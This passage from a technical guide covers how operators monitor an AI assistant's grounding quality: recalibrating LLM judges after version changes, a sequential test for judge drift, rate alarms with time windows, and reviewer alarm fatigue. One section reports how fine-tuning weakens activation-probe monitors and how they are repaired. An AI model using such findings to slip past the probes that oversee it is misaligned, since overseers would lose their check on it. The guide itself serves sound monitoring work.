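A change of judge is often the easiest to correct for, because the human labels on old answers remain valid. The operator rescores the calibration set with the new judge and computes a new threshold. This works only if the new judge still separates good answers from bad ones.

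In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three open models and their successors score the same machine learning research proposals with the same prompts. Qwen 3.6 scored them about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Gemma 4 gave lower scores than Gemma 3 on a set that included deliberately chosen good and flawed proposals. On 220 other proposals, the difference was small and could have been chance. An operator should therefore check a new judge on ordinary answers as well as on clear examples.

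Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote specific comments about each one, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the identical scores. When it replaced version 3.1, 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed. The figure for Qwen was 37%, though some of that is ordinary variation between runs. On code reviews, Mistral Small 3.2 could still tell good work from bad.

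Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls before switching to a new judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down, recalibration is enough. If their order has changed, the operator has to rescore the cases. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the operator shouldn't use the new judge.

Newer or larger judges aren't reliably more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax, and found a robust gain in accuracy only between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up.

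Operators should keep the judge on one version where they can, but the provider may withdraw that version. This happened during the essay-grading study in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). In the same study, one upgrade within a model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays caught four of the study's five shifts.

A fixed set of labelled answers also helps to separate a changed judge from a worse assistant. The assistant can't affect old answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turned this into a continuous test. In a simplified version with one score, the monitor regularly rescores a random answer from the set and computes

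g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2.

It then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

1 + λ(q − g),

where q is the average of g before monitoring began and λ is a bet whose size depends only on earlier results. The total grows if the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second total watches for a more lenient judge, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator looks.

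Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result increases the chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, a repeated test at the 5% level raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method detected an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs.

### Probes after a model update

A probe depends on the internals of one particular model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of update to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

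AUROC understated how much the updates weakened alarms with a low false alarm rate. Across all updates, the median AUROC of probes for high-stakes requests fell by only 0.014, but their median detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. This comparison holds the false alarm rate fixed, so resetting the threshold would not recover the loss.

The information usually survived in a slightly different form. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. But a case could count as repaired after recovering only half of the lost AUROC, so the operator still needs labelled examples to check the threshold.

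*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a drop in AUROC of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 after fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model. An operator can avoid this problem by running the probe on a stand-in model that never changes, although the assistant's answers may still change.

### When 8% becomes 11%

Suppose the share of the invented assistant's answers that are confident but have low grounding rises from 8% to 11%, or from 8,064 a day to 11,000. The rise is far too large to be chance. A shift in the confidence scale can't fully explain it either, because that would move answers between the two low-grounding groups, which together held only 10,880 answers before the rise.

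Two other explanations fit. The assistant may be giving more unsupported answers while both scores behave as before, or the grounding score may now be too low on supported answers, for example because of a new judge.

| Answers per day (invented assistant) | Before | More unsupported answers | Grounding score too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, low grounding | 8,064 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Unsure, low grounding | 2,816 | 4,962 | 3,550 |
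| Unsure, good grounding | 17,984 | 17,250 | 17,250 |
| Confident, good grounding | 71,136 | 66,788 | 68,200 |
| All unsupported answers | 4,000 | 11,058 | 4,000 |
| Unsupported share of the first group | 23.8% | 48.3% | 17.5% |

Without labels, the operator can see the first four rows but not the last two. A count near 4,962 in the second row would support the first explanation but would not prove it, because a change that lowered both scores for some supported answers could produce the same four counts without any additional unsupported answers.

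Labelling a random sample of 100 confident answers with low grounding can distinguish the two explanations. The operator would expect about 48 unsupported answers under the first explanation and 17 under the second. The 95% intervals, 38% to 58% and 11% to 26%, don't overlap. At four minutes per answer, the labelling takes about seven hours.

If the score reads too low, the operator should rescore the calibration set and reset the threshold. If the assistant is giving more unsupported answers, the alarm still works as designed, and the operator should look for the fault in the assistant or its documents. In that case, the low-grounding alarm would have missed about 2,200 unsupported answers a day, up from 800, even though its precision would have risen from 29% to 55%.

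If staff always follow the usual order and review unsure answers with low grounding first, the 4,962 answers of that kind would use up all 3,000 reviews, and nobody would look at the group that first showed the change. Some reviews should therefore go to randomly chosen answers from each group.

### A weekly routine

1. Log both scores for every answer, along with the type of question, the passages used, and the versions of the model, judge, prompts and document index.
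2. Each day, count the answers in each of the four groups, overall and by type of question.
3. Each week, label the alarms that staff review and a random sample of answers that raised no alarm. Record how each case was chosen, so that it gets the right weight.
4. Each week, rescore the fixed set of labelled answers with the current judge.
5. Decide in advance which results will trigger an investigation or a recalibration, and who will carry it out.

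Suppose the weekly sample contains 250 answers that raised no alarm, which take about 17 hours to label. Normally about two of them are unsupported answers that the alarm missed. The sample would contain six or more in about 3% of normal weeks, but in nearly two-thirds of weeks if missed answers rose to 2,200 a day. The sample can therefore reveal a large rise within a few weeks, but detecting smaller changes takes months of pooled samples.

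Reasonable triggers for the invented assistant would be:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new judge or judge prompt | Rescore the calibration set before switching |
| A new or fine-tuned assistant model | Label fresh answers and retest any probe that reads the model |
| A group's share moves by more than one percentage point for a day | Label 100 random answers from that group |
| Six or more unsupported answers in the weekly sample | Label another 500, and recalibrate if detection has fallen |
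| A new topic exceeds 2% of questions | Treat the alarm as untested on that topic |

Weekends and month ends may have their own normal shares, so they should be compared with similar days. Recalibrated thresholds need a new test, like any other change to the rule.

### Alarms on rates over time

An alarm on a rate needs a time window. With a short window, the alarm reacts quickly but also goes off for brief problems. A long window ignores those but keeps the alarm on long after someone has fixed the fault. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, recommends triggering the alarm only when the rate exceeds the limit over both windows. This joint condition on one measurement checks that the problem is large enough to matter (the long window) and still happening (the short window).

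Google starts with a target, such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, and the burn rate is how fast errors use it up. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. One of Google's suggested alarms calls an engineer when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes, by which time 2% of the month's budget has been used. As a guideline, the short window should be a twelfth of the long one.

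These limits don't suit a rate that is normally high. Google notes that for a target of 90%, even a complete failure uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour, so an alarm that requires 2% in an hour could never go off. The invented assistant normally has low grounding on 10.9% of its answers, so its operator needs a different limit, such as a low-grounding rate of 13% over both the last 12 hours and the last hour.

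Suppose a failed update to the document index raises the share to 25% for six hours, with traffic spread evenly. The one-hour window passes the 13% limit after nine minutes. The 12-hour window passes it after 1.8 hours, and the alarm starts. Once someone repairs the index, the one-hour window falls below the limit within 51 minutes and the alarm stops. The 12-hour window alone would have kept the alarm on for about ten hours after the repair.

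This alarm would miss a small, lasting rise, such as the rise from 10.9% to 12.3% after the hypothetical reorganisation of files. Google Cloud's *alerting on budget burn rate* recommends a longer window and a lower limit for slow changes like this. These changes seldom need an immediate response, so an alarm for them can create a task for the next working day.

Small groups are hard to monitor this way. If a service gets ten requests an hour, a single failure produces an hourly error rate of 10%. Google suggests combining related services, but warns that one of them could then fail completely without being noticed. Pooling the assistant's rare topics carries the same risk.

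### When reviewers stop responding

Reviewers may pay less attention when most alarms are false. Some of the best measurements come from hospitals. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. No action was needed for 87.1% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99.0% of those on an ordinary ward.

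The researchers then modelled how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, the modelled time rose from 2.8 minutes for patients with fewer than 30 such needless alarms in the previous two hours to 8.5 minutes for those with 80 or more. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. The study was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and the observed median on the ward didn't rise steadily, so fatigue is only one possible explanation.

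The effect was much smaller in three Swedish emergency departments. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms and found that staff took one second longer to confirm a severe alarm for every 128 additional alarms an hour. Confirming an alarm takes less effort than going to see a patient, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

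Reviewing an answer is closer to reading a reminder on a screen. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 clinicians whose record system suggested vaccinations, tests and other care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Seeing more patients made no clear difference, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline in the months after they were introduced.

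These findings are associations, but they suggest that cutting repeated alarms would help more than redesigning the alarm to look new. If one badly scanned document sets off 200 alarms, the operator should show them to a reviewer as one problem.

Tired reviewers also make more labelling mistakes. If they recognise only half of the unsupported answers, the low-grounding alarm's measured precision falls from 29.4% to 14.7%, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the judge has drifted. To check for this, the operator can mix some answers with known labels into the queue and measure what share of the unsupported ones the reviewers catch. If that share has fallen, the reviewers need fewer alarms or more time for each one before anyone uses their labels to reset a threshold.
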